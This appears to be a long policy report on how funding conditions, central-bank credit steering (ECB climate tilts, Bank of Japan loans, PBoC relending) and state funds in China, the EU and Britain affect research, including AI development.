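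The administration announced the new system before it was fully in place. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Projects that NIH had paused in 2025 were to stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

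### How a funding condition gains reach

A funding condition restricts only researchers who need the funder's money. Under the 2001 limit, a Harvard team with a generous donor could work on new stem-cell lines if it paid for a second laboratory, but a team that depended on federal grants could not. This is probably why less wealthy institutions took longer to recover.

A funder can also apply its conditions to research it doesn't fund. The 2026 policy requires any institution with federal life-science funding to check all its life-science research, including work that other funders support. The institution must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. An institution that fails to do so can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

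Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science grants, and a donor offers it $3 million for a risky virus experiment. Under a rule like the stem-cell limit, the university could accept the gift if it kept the work separate. Under the 2026 policy, failing to report the experiment could cost it up to $1.5 billion in grants over five years. The policy does not forbid the privately funded experiment, but many universities would probably decline to run it. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all privately funded work of this kind would require a new law.

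Grant conditions can also influence companies that receive no grant. By July 2027, NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow federal screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. This gives suppliers that want their business a reason to screen orders. Safety conditions on AI subsidies would face the same limit as those on universities, because a company can refuse the money if complying would cost more than the subsidy is worth.

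### The case for conditions and the objections

Officials can impose a funding condition quickly because they already control the grants. The 2014 pause applied to new funding from the day officials announced it, while a law might have taken years. A condition is also easier to reverse than a law if the danger proves smaller than officials feared. Obama ended the stem-cell limit by executive order, although scientists waited nine more months for the first newly approved lines.

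The same flexibility makes funding conditions unreliable. Stem-cell researchers worked under three presidents with three different policies in less than a decade, and a laboratory cannot easily plan a long project when the policy may change after the next election. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012) argued for larger and steadier federal support. A later president can just as easily withdraw a restriction meant to prevent a lasting danger.

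Withholding public money may not stop research that other funders want. Companies and patients' families supported stem-cell research because they hoped for treatments. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous have fewer obvious private funders, so private money is less likely to replace federal grants, but foreign governments could still pay for them. A delay may be enough if officials only need time to design a review, as they did in 2014, but it is not enough if they believe, as the 2026 policy states, that nobody should do the work anywhere.

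Scientists also object to vague boundaries. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, but the 2026 policy can apply to any biological agent. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that these broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, replies in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list could anticipate everything biologists might create. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Even so, a university that could lose years of funding has good reason to turn down harmless experiments if it is unclear whether the policy covers them.

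The hardest objection to settle is that restrictions stop work that would make people safer. Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, answers that scientists can still study dangerous natural viruses, and he challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from making a virus more dangerous. This is a fair challenge to claims about past benefits, but it does not rule out future ones. Similarly, the ban's supporters cannot identify the accidents it will have prevented.

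## Central banks that steered credit toward greener firms

Central banks lend to commercial banks and sometimes buy company bonds, so they can reach many more borrowers than a research funder can. They can also offer some borrowers better terms than others. The best-documented modern examples of this come from climate policy.

Central banks steered credit long before the climate measures of the 2020s. From the 1950s until 1991 the Bank of Japan used *window guidance*, under which its officials told the large commercial banks each quarter how much they could increase their lending. The limits had no legal force, but banks that depended on the central bank for funds had good reason to obey. Some borrowers avoided the limits by turning to insurers and other lenders outside the system, and economists still disagree about how far window guidance restrained total credit. The climate measures are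 much milder, because they change the terms of credit only slightly and do not limit how much banks lend.

### How the ECB tilted its bond purchases

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area, together called the Eurosystem, began buying company bonds in 2016, when inflation was too low. Buying a bond raises its price and lowers its yield, the return an investor earns on it, so the company can offer a lower rate on its next bond. By early 2022 the main programme held €333 billion of company bonds (Eliet-Doillet, *Can unconventional monetary policy contribute to climate action?*). At first the Eurosystem bought each company's bonds roughly in proportion to the amount the company had issued. Central bankers call this *market neutrality*, because it is meant to avoid favouring any company.

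In October 2022 the Eurosystem began to tilt its purchases toward companies with better climate records. The ECB's *Frequently asked questions on incorporating climate change considerations into corporate bond purchases* (2025) explains the method. Staff gave each company a climate score with three parts:

- past greenhouse gas emissions, compared both with companies in the same industry and with all companies
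- targets for future cuts, with higher marks if the targets were scientifically based and the company kept to them
- the quality of its emissions data, including whether an outside body had checked them

A company that did not report its emissions received the lowest mark for both targets and data. The Eurosystem then gave higher-scoring companies more weight in the benchmark that guided its purchases, and raised the limit on how much it could buy from them. It bought only shorter-term bonds from low-scoring companies, and gave some preference to newly issued *green bonds*, which companies sell to pay for environmental projects.

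Suppose two companies have issued equal amounts of bonds, and the Eurosystem has €100 million to spend. Under market neutrality, it spends €50 million on each company's bonds. If the tilt raises the cleaner company's weight by 30% and lowers the other's by 30%, the split becomes €65 million and €35 million. The actual weights are unknown because the Eurosystem kept individual companies' scores secret.

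The Eurosystem applied the tilt only to the money it reinvested as old bonds matured, because it did not use low scores as a reason to sell bonds it already held. Responsible Investor's *ECB announces climate tilt to €30bn annual corporate bond reinvestments* put this money at about €30 billion a year, or less than a tenth of the holdings. The Eurosystem could stop buying more bonds from a company until its score improved, but it did not exclude any industry.

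Inflation was by then too high, and the ECB soon stopped buying bonds. It ended reinvestment under the main programme in July 2023, nine months after the tilt began, and under a smaller pandemic programme at the end of 2024. A preference attached to bond purchases loses its effect when monetary policy requires the purchases to end. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, recognises this weakness in *Greening Monetary Policy Operations* (2026).

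### Climate risk in collateral

Central banks lend to banks whether or not they are buying bonds. Banks that borrow from the ECB must provide collateral, and the ECB lends less than the collateral's market value, a reduction called a *haircut*, in case the price falls. Since 15 June 2026 the ECB has applied a further reduction, the *climate factor*, to company bonds that could lose value in a sudden shift away from fossil fuels.

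Broeders and Gybas (2026), in *Climate factors*, explain the calculation. The ECB first gives each bond an uncertainty score:

score = sector shock × company exposure × √(years to maturity)

The sector shock is the estimated fall in asset values across an industry. Company exposure depends on a firm's emissions, targets and disclosures. The score rises with the square root of the bond's maturity, so a nine-year bond scores three times as high as a one-year bond from the same company. The ECB then converts the score into a climate factor slightly below one. A bank with a €100 bond and a 10% haircut could previously borrow €90. With a climate factor of 0.978, it can borrow about €88.

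Utilities, materials and transport companies tend to receive the largest reductions, and software companies some of the smallest. So if the rule affects AI at all, it does so by slightly favouring the bonds of software firms over those of the power companies that supply data centres.

The effect has probably been small so far. Company bonds have made up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge to the Eurosystem, according to *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks* (Serrano Rodriguez, 2026). Loans to companies and public bodies make up as much as 30%. The ECB (2026) plans to extend the climate factor to some company loans by the end of 2027 at the earliest. The maximum reduction would be 5% for both bonds and loans.

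Serrano Rodriguez gives the example of a €25,000 loan with a 27% haircut. A bank can borrow €18,250 against it without a climate factor and €17,337.50 with the maximum reduction, which is €912.50 less. If borrowing the €912.50 elsewhere cost the bank half a percentage point more, it would pay an extra €4.56 a year, or about 0.02% of the loan. Few borrowers would notice if the bank passed this on. The factor could matter more in a crisis, when banks need to borrow as much as they can, or if other lenders copy the ECB's assessment of risk.

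The Bank of England plans to go further in one respect. From 31 October 2026 it will stop accepting bonds as collateral from companies that earn their revenue from mining thermal coal, and it will lend less against bonds from other exposed industries. Company bonds are less than 1% of its collateral. Its rules on mortgages probably matter more, because mortgages are its largest class of collateral. In 2024 it decided to exclude mortgages on homes below the minimum energy-efficiency standard.

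### The Bank of Japan's climate loans

In 2021 the Bank of Japan opened a relending facility, which lends to commercial banks to fund loans and investments that they consider helpful against climate change. In 2022 FX Empire's *BOJ to conduct annual survey on climate finance to nurture ESG market* reported that the central bank offered this money twice a year at zero interest, and that banks could renew the loans until 2030. By then it had lent 3.6 trillion yen ($26 billion) to 63 institutions.

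Zero interest was a small advantage when Japanese short-term rates were already about zero. The assurance of funding until 2030 may have been worth more to a bank lending for a wind farm or a factory. By June 2026 the Bank of Japan had raised its main rate to about 1%, according to its briefing for the cabinet's monthly economic meeting (2026). A loan on the original terms would now save a bank about one percentage point a year in interest.

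Participating banks choose their own lending, NGFS notes, and the central bank does not decide which projects qualify. The banks must, however, publish information about their climate work. In a statement of October 2021 republished by Publicnow (2021), the Bank of Japan argued that this disclosure would let markets discipline banks that made weak claims. The campaign group Positive Money disagrees, arguing in *BOJ urged to abandon market neutral approach towards climate risks* that banks can call almost anything green and still get the money. A scheme for "safe" AI would have the same problem if each lender could write its own definition.

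China, Hungary and Malaysia have similar schemes with narrower rules on who qualifies. Malaysia's central bank funds loans of up to 10 million ringgit for smaller firms that are cutting their emissions, and Hungary's has funded cheap mortgages on energy-efficient homes.

The ECB has so far held back from green lending. NGFS reports that its governing council considered it premature because definitions and data were inadequate and inflation was the priority. *Unlocking the ECB's green potential* (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, 2026) explains that the idea has returned since the ECB decided in 2024 that its future long-term lending should help support a greener economy. *In everyone's interest* (Jourdan, 2025) proposes lower rates for banks that finance green investment. Jourdan and co-authors had earlier suggested a discount of one to two percentage points, according to NGFS. Reporting costs might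 cancel out a smaller discount, while a larger one would cost the central bank more and be harder to justify under its mandate.

### What happened to yields and emissions

Central-bank purchases appear to have made borrowing cheaper for companies that issued green bonds. Bremus, Schütze and Zaklan (2021), in *The Impact of ECB Corporate Sector Purchases on European Green Bonds*, compared green bonds that the ECB could buy with those it could not. They found that the ECB's main and pandemic purchase programmes both significantly improved financing conditions for the eligible bonds.

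Investors already accept lower yields on green bonds, which makes the effect of central banks' steering harder to measure. Fornari, Pianeselli and Zaghini matched green bonds with similar conventional ones and found that the green label alone lowered yields by 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points).

*Unconventionally Green* (Zaghini, 2024) studied the pandemic purchases by comparing green bonds with conventional ones, eligible bonds with ineligible ones, and yields before the programme with yields after it. Combining these comparisons removes the effect of any general rise in the popularity of green bonds. The remaining effect was a fall of 51 basis points in the yields of eligible green bonds, about a fifth of the cost of issuing a bond.

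An announcement alone may have had some effect. In July 2021 the ECB unexpectedly gave climate change a prominent place in its strategy review. Eliet-Doillet and Maino found in *Can Unconventional Monetary Policy Contribute to Climate Action?* that yields on eligible green bonds then fell relative to those on comparable conventional bonds, and that euro-area companies issued more green bonds. None of these results isolates the effect of the tilt that began in 2022. They also concern green bonds, while the tilt depended mainly on the issuing company's record.

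The evidence on emissions is weaker. ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio* reports that the portfolio's carbon intensity fell from 266 tonnes per million euros in 2021 to 165 in 2024. The ECB's tilt toward greener firms accounted for about 26% of the fall, or 26 tonnes. Most of the rest came from companies reducing their own emissions, possibly because of energy prices, regulation or carbon charges. A portfolio can also become cleaner without changing global emissions if another investor buys the bonds the central bank avoids.

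Even the largest of these yield effects would make little difference to the cost of AI chips. In the earlier example of $10 billion of chips, cutting the 12% financing cost by 51 basis points would lower the yearly payment by only about 1%.

### Market neutrality, mandate and democracy

Defenders of market neutrality argue that a central bank should influence the economy as a whole and let elected governments decide which industries to favor. Politicians allow central banks to set interest rates independently because the task is narrow and the public can judge the result by the inflation rate. Choosing which companies deserve cheaper credit is closer to industrial policy, and voters cannot remove a central banker whose choices they dislike.

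Critics answer that buying in proportion to the bond market already favours some industries. Power companies and manufacturers sell many more bonds than most service firms because they have plants to pay for. Greenpeace's *The ECB Paris gap* calculated that carbon-intensive sectors made up 58% of the ECB's company bonds in June 2022 but produced only 31% of the euro area's economic output. Greenpeace campaigns for greener purchases, but Eliet-Doillet also describes the neutral portfolio as skewed toward high-emission sectors. A defender of neutrality can reply that a central bank has to buy the bonds that exist, and that matching each sector's share of the economy would mean buying heavily from small markets and distorting their prices. Similarly, if AI companies became some of the largest bond issuers, a neutral programme would automatically lend them more.

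The legal dispute is over what central banks may consider. The ECB's primary duty is to keep prices stable, and its secondary duty is to support the European Union's general economic policies, which include climate goals. When the ECB announced the tilt in July 2022, its president, Christine Lagarde, called the measures "within our mandate". BNN Bloomberg's *ECB to tilt corporate bond holdings to reflect climate risk* quotes an ECB policymaker as saying that climate considerations "cannot stand in the way of our monetary policy needs". The ECB put price stability first when it ended its purchases to fight inflation, even though that also ended the tilt.

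The ECB also justifies its rules as protection against financial losses. This argument is easier to defend, because any lender may ask for more collateral against a risky asset. But it gives the ECB little reason to subsidise a risky green project. The NGFS points out that cheap green loans lower a central bank's risk only if they move its funding into assets that are both greener and safer. Jourdan argues more broadly that climate change threatens price stability, so supporting the transition is part of a central bank's main task. Opponents could object that the same reasoning applies to almost anything that affects prices, including housing, food and energy.

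Elected politicians can settle some of the dispute by changing the law. Hungary's parliament gave its central bank an environmental duty in May 2021, a few months before the cheap mortgage scheme began. When legislators define green investment, central bankers also do not have to write their own definitions. The Council on Economic Policies' *Bank of Japan Survey Reveals the Fragility of Climate-Risk Pricing* argues that climate policy should stay with Japan's government, while the Bank of Japan considers climate risk when it manages its own assets.

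### Interest rates and innovation

Ordinary interest-rate policy also affects research, even when a central bank isn't trying to favour an industry. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, measured this effect in the United States. They looked at changes in the main interest rate that economic conditions did not explain, mostly between 1969 and 2007, and followed research activity over the next few years. Simply comparing high-rate and low-rate years would have been misleading, because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong.

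They estimate these declines after an unexpected rise of one percentage point:

| Measure | Decline | Time after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in intellectual property, including research | About 1% | Within 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | About 3% | 2–3 years |
| Venture capital investment | Up to 25% | 1–3 years |
| Patents in important technologies | Up to 9% | 2–4 years |

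The venture capital figure is imprecise because the historical data vary widely. Patents in less important technologies fell by less, which suggests that higher rates do more than remove wasteful projects. Ma and Zimmermann use earlier research on how innovation affects growth to calculate that output could be 1% lower after another five years. Unexpected rate cuts had roughly the opposite effects.

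Higher interest rates appear to reduce innovation by weakening demand and making investors more cautious. When demand is weak, new products are likely to earn less, so even large companies with plenty of money patent less. Cautious investors put less money into young companies, even those whose products are years from sale. Bond purchases may have had the opposite effect. Ma and Zimmermann cite work by Grimm, Laeven and Popov suggesting that companies whose bonds the ECB could buy became more innovative.

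A general rate rise is nevertheless a poor way to slow one industry. Increasing the cost of financing the $10 billion of chips from 12% to 13% would raise the yearly payment by about 2.5%, while increasing the rate on a 30-year mortgage from 6% to 7% would raise the payment by 11%. A rate rise would therefore hurt home buyers and builders far more than companies that replace their equipment every five years. Some AI companies would even earn more, since one more percentage point of interest on Anthropic's $132 billion of cash and short-term investments would bring in about $1.3 billion a year.

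AI investment also grew during the last sharp rise in rates. American venture capital fell by about 30% a year from its 2021 peak, but investment in generative AI recovered in 2023, largely because Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. Ma and Zimmermann later found that overall venture capital recovered in early 2025, with much of the money going to American information-technology companies. They also note that electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and that computerisation continued through the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Their estimates describe ordinary periods, and a technology that investors expect to be extremely profitable may respond much less to higher rates.

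### Central banks and AI

None of the European, British or Japanese climate measures described here includes a preference for or against AI, though China's central bank offers cheap funding for technology loans. In the Bank of Japan's *Outlook for Economic Activity and Prices* (July 2026), policymakers expect worldwide demand for AI to support Japanese growth and raise semiconductor prices. This forecast does not give AI companies better or worse access to credit.

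The law would probably make it easier for the ECB to favour AI than to restrict it, because the ECB has a secondary duty to support EU policies and the EU wants more computing capacity for AI. The ECB could still reduce the collateral value of AI companies' debt, as it now does for companies exposed to climate policy, if it believed that past prices understated the risk of loss. It would have to base the reduction on that risk, not on a wish to slow research.

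## China's state funds and directed credit for AI

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBoC), runs relending facilities of the kind the ECB has held back from, and these now support AI among other industries. Central government funds also buy shares in chipmakers and AI companies, provinces and cities run their own funds and subsidise computing, and state-owned banks lend to firms that ministries recommend. In October 2026, 100 billion yuan was worth about $15 billion.

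### The chip fund and the AI fund

The largest central fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the *Big Fund*, which has bought shares in semiconductor companies since 2014. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts its first round at 138.7 billion yuan, its second, in 2019, at 204 billion, and its third, in 2024, at 344 billion, for a total of about 687 billion. The first round supported the chip foundry SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA. According to Zhang (2025), the third round has 19 state backers, including the Finance Ministry and the six largest state-owned banks.

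In January 2025 the third round supplied 60 billion yuan for a separate National AI Industry Investment Fund. The industry and finance ministries set it up to invest in early-stage projects, as Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. The fund has invested slowly. *AI investments of three national funds* (2026), from the newsletter Zhantou Guancha, reports about 16 deals in 21 months, based on a search of company registers and press reports. Disclosed amounts total about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. The true figure may be higher, because the fund has never published a list of its investments. The deals include the model developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the video generator Kling and several robot makers.

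State-owned companies also invest in AI. China Mobile, the country's largest phone operator, has a fund of 26 billion yuan. About 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, robotics or quantum computing, according to Zhantou Guancha. In March 2025 the national planning agency announced a venture fund that it expected to attract $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*.

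### Local funds, vouchers and cheap electricity

Provinces and cities invest mainly through *government guidance funds*, which combine public and private money and direct it to chosen industries. ChinaTalk reports that nearly a quarter of the capital these funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, many of which don't train large models. Shanghai's Science and Technology Commission describes city funds worth 100 billion yuan for the city's leading industries (chips, biomedicine and AI) and for newer technologies.

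Some cities also issue *compute vouchers*, which refund part of what a company pays to rent processing capacity. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year. Vouchers reach model developers more directly than chip subsidies do, but the sums suit start-ups. Shanghai's whole allocation would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's compute at the rate it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

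Electricity discounts favour Chinese hardware. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, while centres with foreign chips paid the full price. Chinese chips needed roughly 30–50% more electricity for the same work. With the full discount, a data centre whose Chinese chips use 40% more electricity pays 30% less for power than one with Nvidia chips. But electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so the discount lowers the total by only a few per cent, too little to make up for a much slower chip.

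### One yuan through the relending facility

The PBoC opened a 200 billion yuan relending facility for technology firms in 2022. In April 2024 it opened a larger one, for technological innovation and equipment upgrades. Li (2024), in *Relending Facility to Spur Sci-tech Innovation*, reports that 21 national institutions could use it, and that they could renew each one-year loan twice. The central bank has since improved the terms several times:

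| Date | Ceiling (yuan) | Rate banks pay | Share of each loan refinanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 500 billion | 1.75% | 60% |
| May 2025 | 800 billion | 1.5% | 60% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 trillion | 1.25% | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.4 trillion | 1.25% | 100% |

Caixin Global describes the expansions up to January 2026. The latest change appears in JRJ's *Central bank releases third-quarter monetary policy report* (2026).

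Ministries draw up lists of candidate firms and projects, and banks decide which ones to lend to. Shanghai's commission recommended 2,798 companies to the science ministry, but only 705 passed. In 2026 the authorities widened the relending programme to 14 sectors, including AI, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan*.

Suppose an AI company on one of these lists borrows one yuan to buy servers. At 3% interest, the average rate on company loans in June 2026, it owes the bank 3 fen (hundredths of a yuan) a year. The bank can borrow the whole yuan from the PBoC for 1.25 fen a year, which leaves 1.75 fen for its costs, losses and profit. Under the earlier terms, it could borrow only 60 fen this way and had to find the other 40 elsewhere. If the company also qualifies for an interest subsidy, the Finance Ministry pays 1.5 fen a year, half of the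 company's interest.

The subsidy matters more to the borrower than the central bank's money does. In June, banks were paying an average of 1.28% on new fixed-term deposits and 1.48% on three-month certificates of deposit, which they sell to investors (People's Bank of China, 2026). Borrowing from the PBoC at 1.25% therefore saves a bank at most about 0.23 percentage points in interest. Banks may still value the assured funding, and the PBoC gives them another reason to take part by using its regular assessment of banks to encourage technology lending. This pressure is looser than the quarterly limits of Japan's window guidance.

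Large developers gain almost nothing from the interest subsidy for smaller private firms. The Finance Ministry's notice on loan subsidies (2026) offers 1.5 percentage points of interest for up to two years, on no more than 50 million yuan of loans per borrower. A company can receive at most 1.5 million yuan, or 3% of the price of the equipment it buys with the loan. That may help a small robotics firm, but training a frontier model costs far more than 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million).

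If the company defaults, the bank bears the loss and still has to repay the People's Bank of China (PBoC). The PBoC says of a similar facility for private firms that banks make their own decisions and carry their own risk. However, the state is the main shareholder of the largest banks, so taxpayers indirectly share any losses. Technology bonds are a partial exception, because in 2025 the PBoC created a 200 billion yuan scheme with local governments and guarantors to cover part of investors' losses.

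Because banks carry the risk, they prefer borrowers with assets they can seize. The banking scholar Guo, quoted in MNI's *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*, notes that banks favour firms with collateral and steady cash flow, and that technology start-ups usually have neither. A chipmaker can pledge its buildings and machines, but a model developer that rents its computers has mostly staff and software. Directed credit therefore tends to go to hardware companies, even where the rules treat them and model developers alike.

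State banks also support AI outside the relending facility. The PBoC lends to policy banks, which serve government aims, so that they can put capital into large projects, and the PBoC lists AI as a priority. In January 2025 Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years to companies along the AI supply chain. The financing covers loans, bonds and shares, so the figure is a business target rather than a grant.

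The volume of lending is large, but its effect is uncertain. Eligible loans under the relending programme totalled 1.5 trillion yuan by the end of April 2026, according to a State Council briefing relayed by Webull (2026), but that figure also covers sectors such as greenhouse farming and shop equipment. Loans to small technology firms grew by 20.1% in the year to September 2026, against 4.8% for all loans (Huang, 2026, *PBoC report*). Some of that growth would have happened anyway. The programme's ceiling equals about 3% of the 44.1 trillion yuan of technology loans that MNI reports for June 2025, so banks fund most technology lending in other ways.

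### What reaches the model developers

Chipmakers have received much more state capital than model developers have. The Big Fund has raised about 627 billion yuan for semiconductors, excluding the money it passed to the AI fund. The AI fund has disclosed investments of 5.4 billion yuan, in companies that include robot makers as well as model developers. The comparison is rough because the Big Fund has not invested everything it raised and local funds also support model developers.

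DeepSeek, whose cheap and openly available models made it famous in 2025, shows how the state's role has grown. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money for years. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Big Fund was leading the company's first outside round, but the final figures were different. *DeepSeek's second funding round closes!* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the round raised about 51 billion yuan in June, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent, and about 980 million, or 2%, from the national AI fund.

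State-owned companies took a much larger part in the second round, which reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. *Has DeepSeek's hundred-billion round closed?* (Liu, 2026) cites press reports that state capital made up 27%, although DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts. That share is plausible because, according to the company register, China Mobile, China Telecom, the brokerage CITIC Securities and a fund linked to the state insurer China Life together hold 23% of the partnership through which the new investors bought in. If the reports are right, state investors supplied about 29 billion yuan, or 19%, of the two rounds combined.

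The state investors gained little control over DeepSeek. Of the outside investors in both rounds, only the national AI fund has votes, and ITHome's *DeepSeek closes new hundred-billion round* (2026) reports that Liang holds about 67%. Yang's *DeepSeek's hundred-billion round closes* (2026) reports that some state investors stayed out because their rules did not allow them to invest through the partnership.

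Other leading start-ups have state shareholders. China Daily reports that Moonshot took money from a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile. In March 2025 Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, pay for their models mainly from their own businesses.

State money probably made little difference to how much DeepSeek could raise. The company first sought 50 billion yuan in the second round, then doubled the target because investor demand was strong. Yang describes DeepSeek turning away some investors and refusing to negotiate terms with others. Private investors could probably have replaced most of the state's share. A developer less popular with investors might depend much more on state money.

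Even with this support, Chinese start-ups have much less to spend than their American rivals. DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, which would pay for seven months of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. DeepSeek plans to spend much of its money on computing power. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the regions that offered cheap power for Chinese chips.

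### Productivity, waste and chip supply

Studies of earlier Chinese subsidies are mostly discouraging. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, compared direct subsidies with productivity at companies listed on China's stock exchanges between 2007 and 2018. Less productive firms tended to receive more, and subsidized firms tended to have slower productivity growth afterwards. Subsidies meant for research or new equipment did no better. The result is a correlation, and officials may have helped some firms because they were already in trouble. But the result does not support the idea that the state picked the most promising firms.

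*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that the country's subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4% of national output a year. These policies may have lowered China's overall productivity by 1.2% by drawing workers and capital into favoured industries.

Research on AI investment is more favourable. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that state funds backed firms with weaker early signs of success than private funds did, yet those firms then grew faster. State money may have reached good companies that private investors overlooked, especially outside the main technology centres. However, fast growth is easier for a small firm, and a state shareholder can help a company win public contracts. None of these studies covers the AI fund or the relending terms of 2026.

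The chip programme has had expensive failures. Local officials in Wuhan supported HSMC, a chip plant with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan that collapsed in 2020 before it produced anything. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several executives connected with the fund. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group in which the fund had invested. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

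Local governments also built data centres faster than customers could fill them. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. In July, Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus. Some centres were in remote provinces or had chips poorly suited to what customers wanted. The share of idle capacity may have fallen since then, because large funding rounds in 2026 have given developers more money to rent or buy compute.

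Domestic chip supply has improved, and the Big Fund's companies are among the main contributors. In 2023 SMIC made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone without the most modern lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Export controls keep those machines out of China. YMTC has become a serious competitor in memory chips. But China remains far behind in AI chips. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and forecast that the share would fall. The effect of subsidies is also hard to separate from that of export controls, which gave Chinese manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

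### Can public money offset export controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Supporters of directed finance argue that private companies alone would not build a domestic replacement quickly enough. Developers that can still get Nvidia chips will usually prefer them, because they are faster and programmers already know the software. Chinese suppliers then lack the orders they need to improve. Patient shareholders can keep a chipmaker funded through years of losses, while cheap power and vouchers give customers a reason to try its products. Better software for Chinese chips may follow, since DeepSeek has worked with Huawei on programming tools for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026).

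Limits on foreign investment strengthen this case. The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that in April 2026 China began to require strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American money. With much foreign capital gone, start-ups that cannot attract investment from Tencent may have few investors other than the state.

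If SMIC's output depends on equipment that foreign suppliers are not allowed to sell to it, extra loans to data centres will mostly raise the price of the chips it can already make. Investment in Chinese equipment makers addresses the equipment shortage more directly, but those companies may need many years to catch up.

Critics of directed finance worry that local officials will back a chip plant or data centre in their own district even if a neighbouring city is building the same thing. State funds may also displace private investors instead of adding to them. The data firm PitchBook, as reported by JawaPos, counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with state-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Yet the total value of Chinese AI deals had stayed at about $10–11 billion a year since 2024, so more state deals had not brought more money into the industry. DeepSeek's funding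 rounds in 2026 then far exceeded that total.

Defenders of the subsidies point to solar panels and electric cars, an example ChinaTalk also weighs against the charge of waste. China subsidised too many manufacturers in both industries, and many failed, but the survivors became some of the cheapest producers in the world. The comparison fits chipmaking better than data centres. Engineers who have learned to run a chip plant can take their skills elsewhere if their employer fails, but the chips in an empty data centre lose most of their value within a few years.

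## Publicly financed computing in the European Union and Britain

The European Union plans to support AI mainly by buying processing time from up to seven *AI gigafactories*, very large data centres for training and running advanced models, which it wants private consortia to build. The British government owns a few supercomputers outright and has a unit that invests in young AI companies. Both the EU and Britain want their researchers and companies to depend less on American suppliers.

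### From €200 billion to €1 billion

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the InvestAI programme in Paris in February 2025. Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), describes it as an attempt to mobilise up to €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors pledged about €150 billion of that total, and the Commission set aside €20 billion of the rest for gigafactories.

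e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Commission has since halved the planned public support for gigafactories to €10 billion, which now includes national contributions. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. The EU's half of the public money is up to €5 billion, but EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) show that only €1 billion is available before the current EU budget ends in 2027.

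| Sum | Purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI target, public and private | Announced |
| €30 billion | Gigafactories: €10 billion public, €20 billion private | Announced |
| €4 billion | EU purchases of computing time, second phase | Depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget |
| €1 billion | EU purchases of computing time, first phase | Available, but no contract signed |
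| Nothing | Payments to gigafactories for computing time | Start when a site opens |

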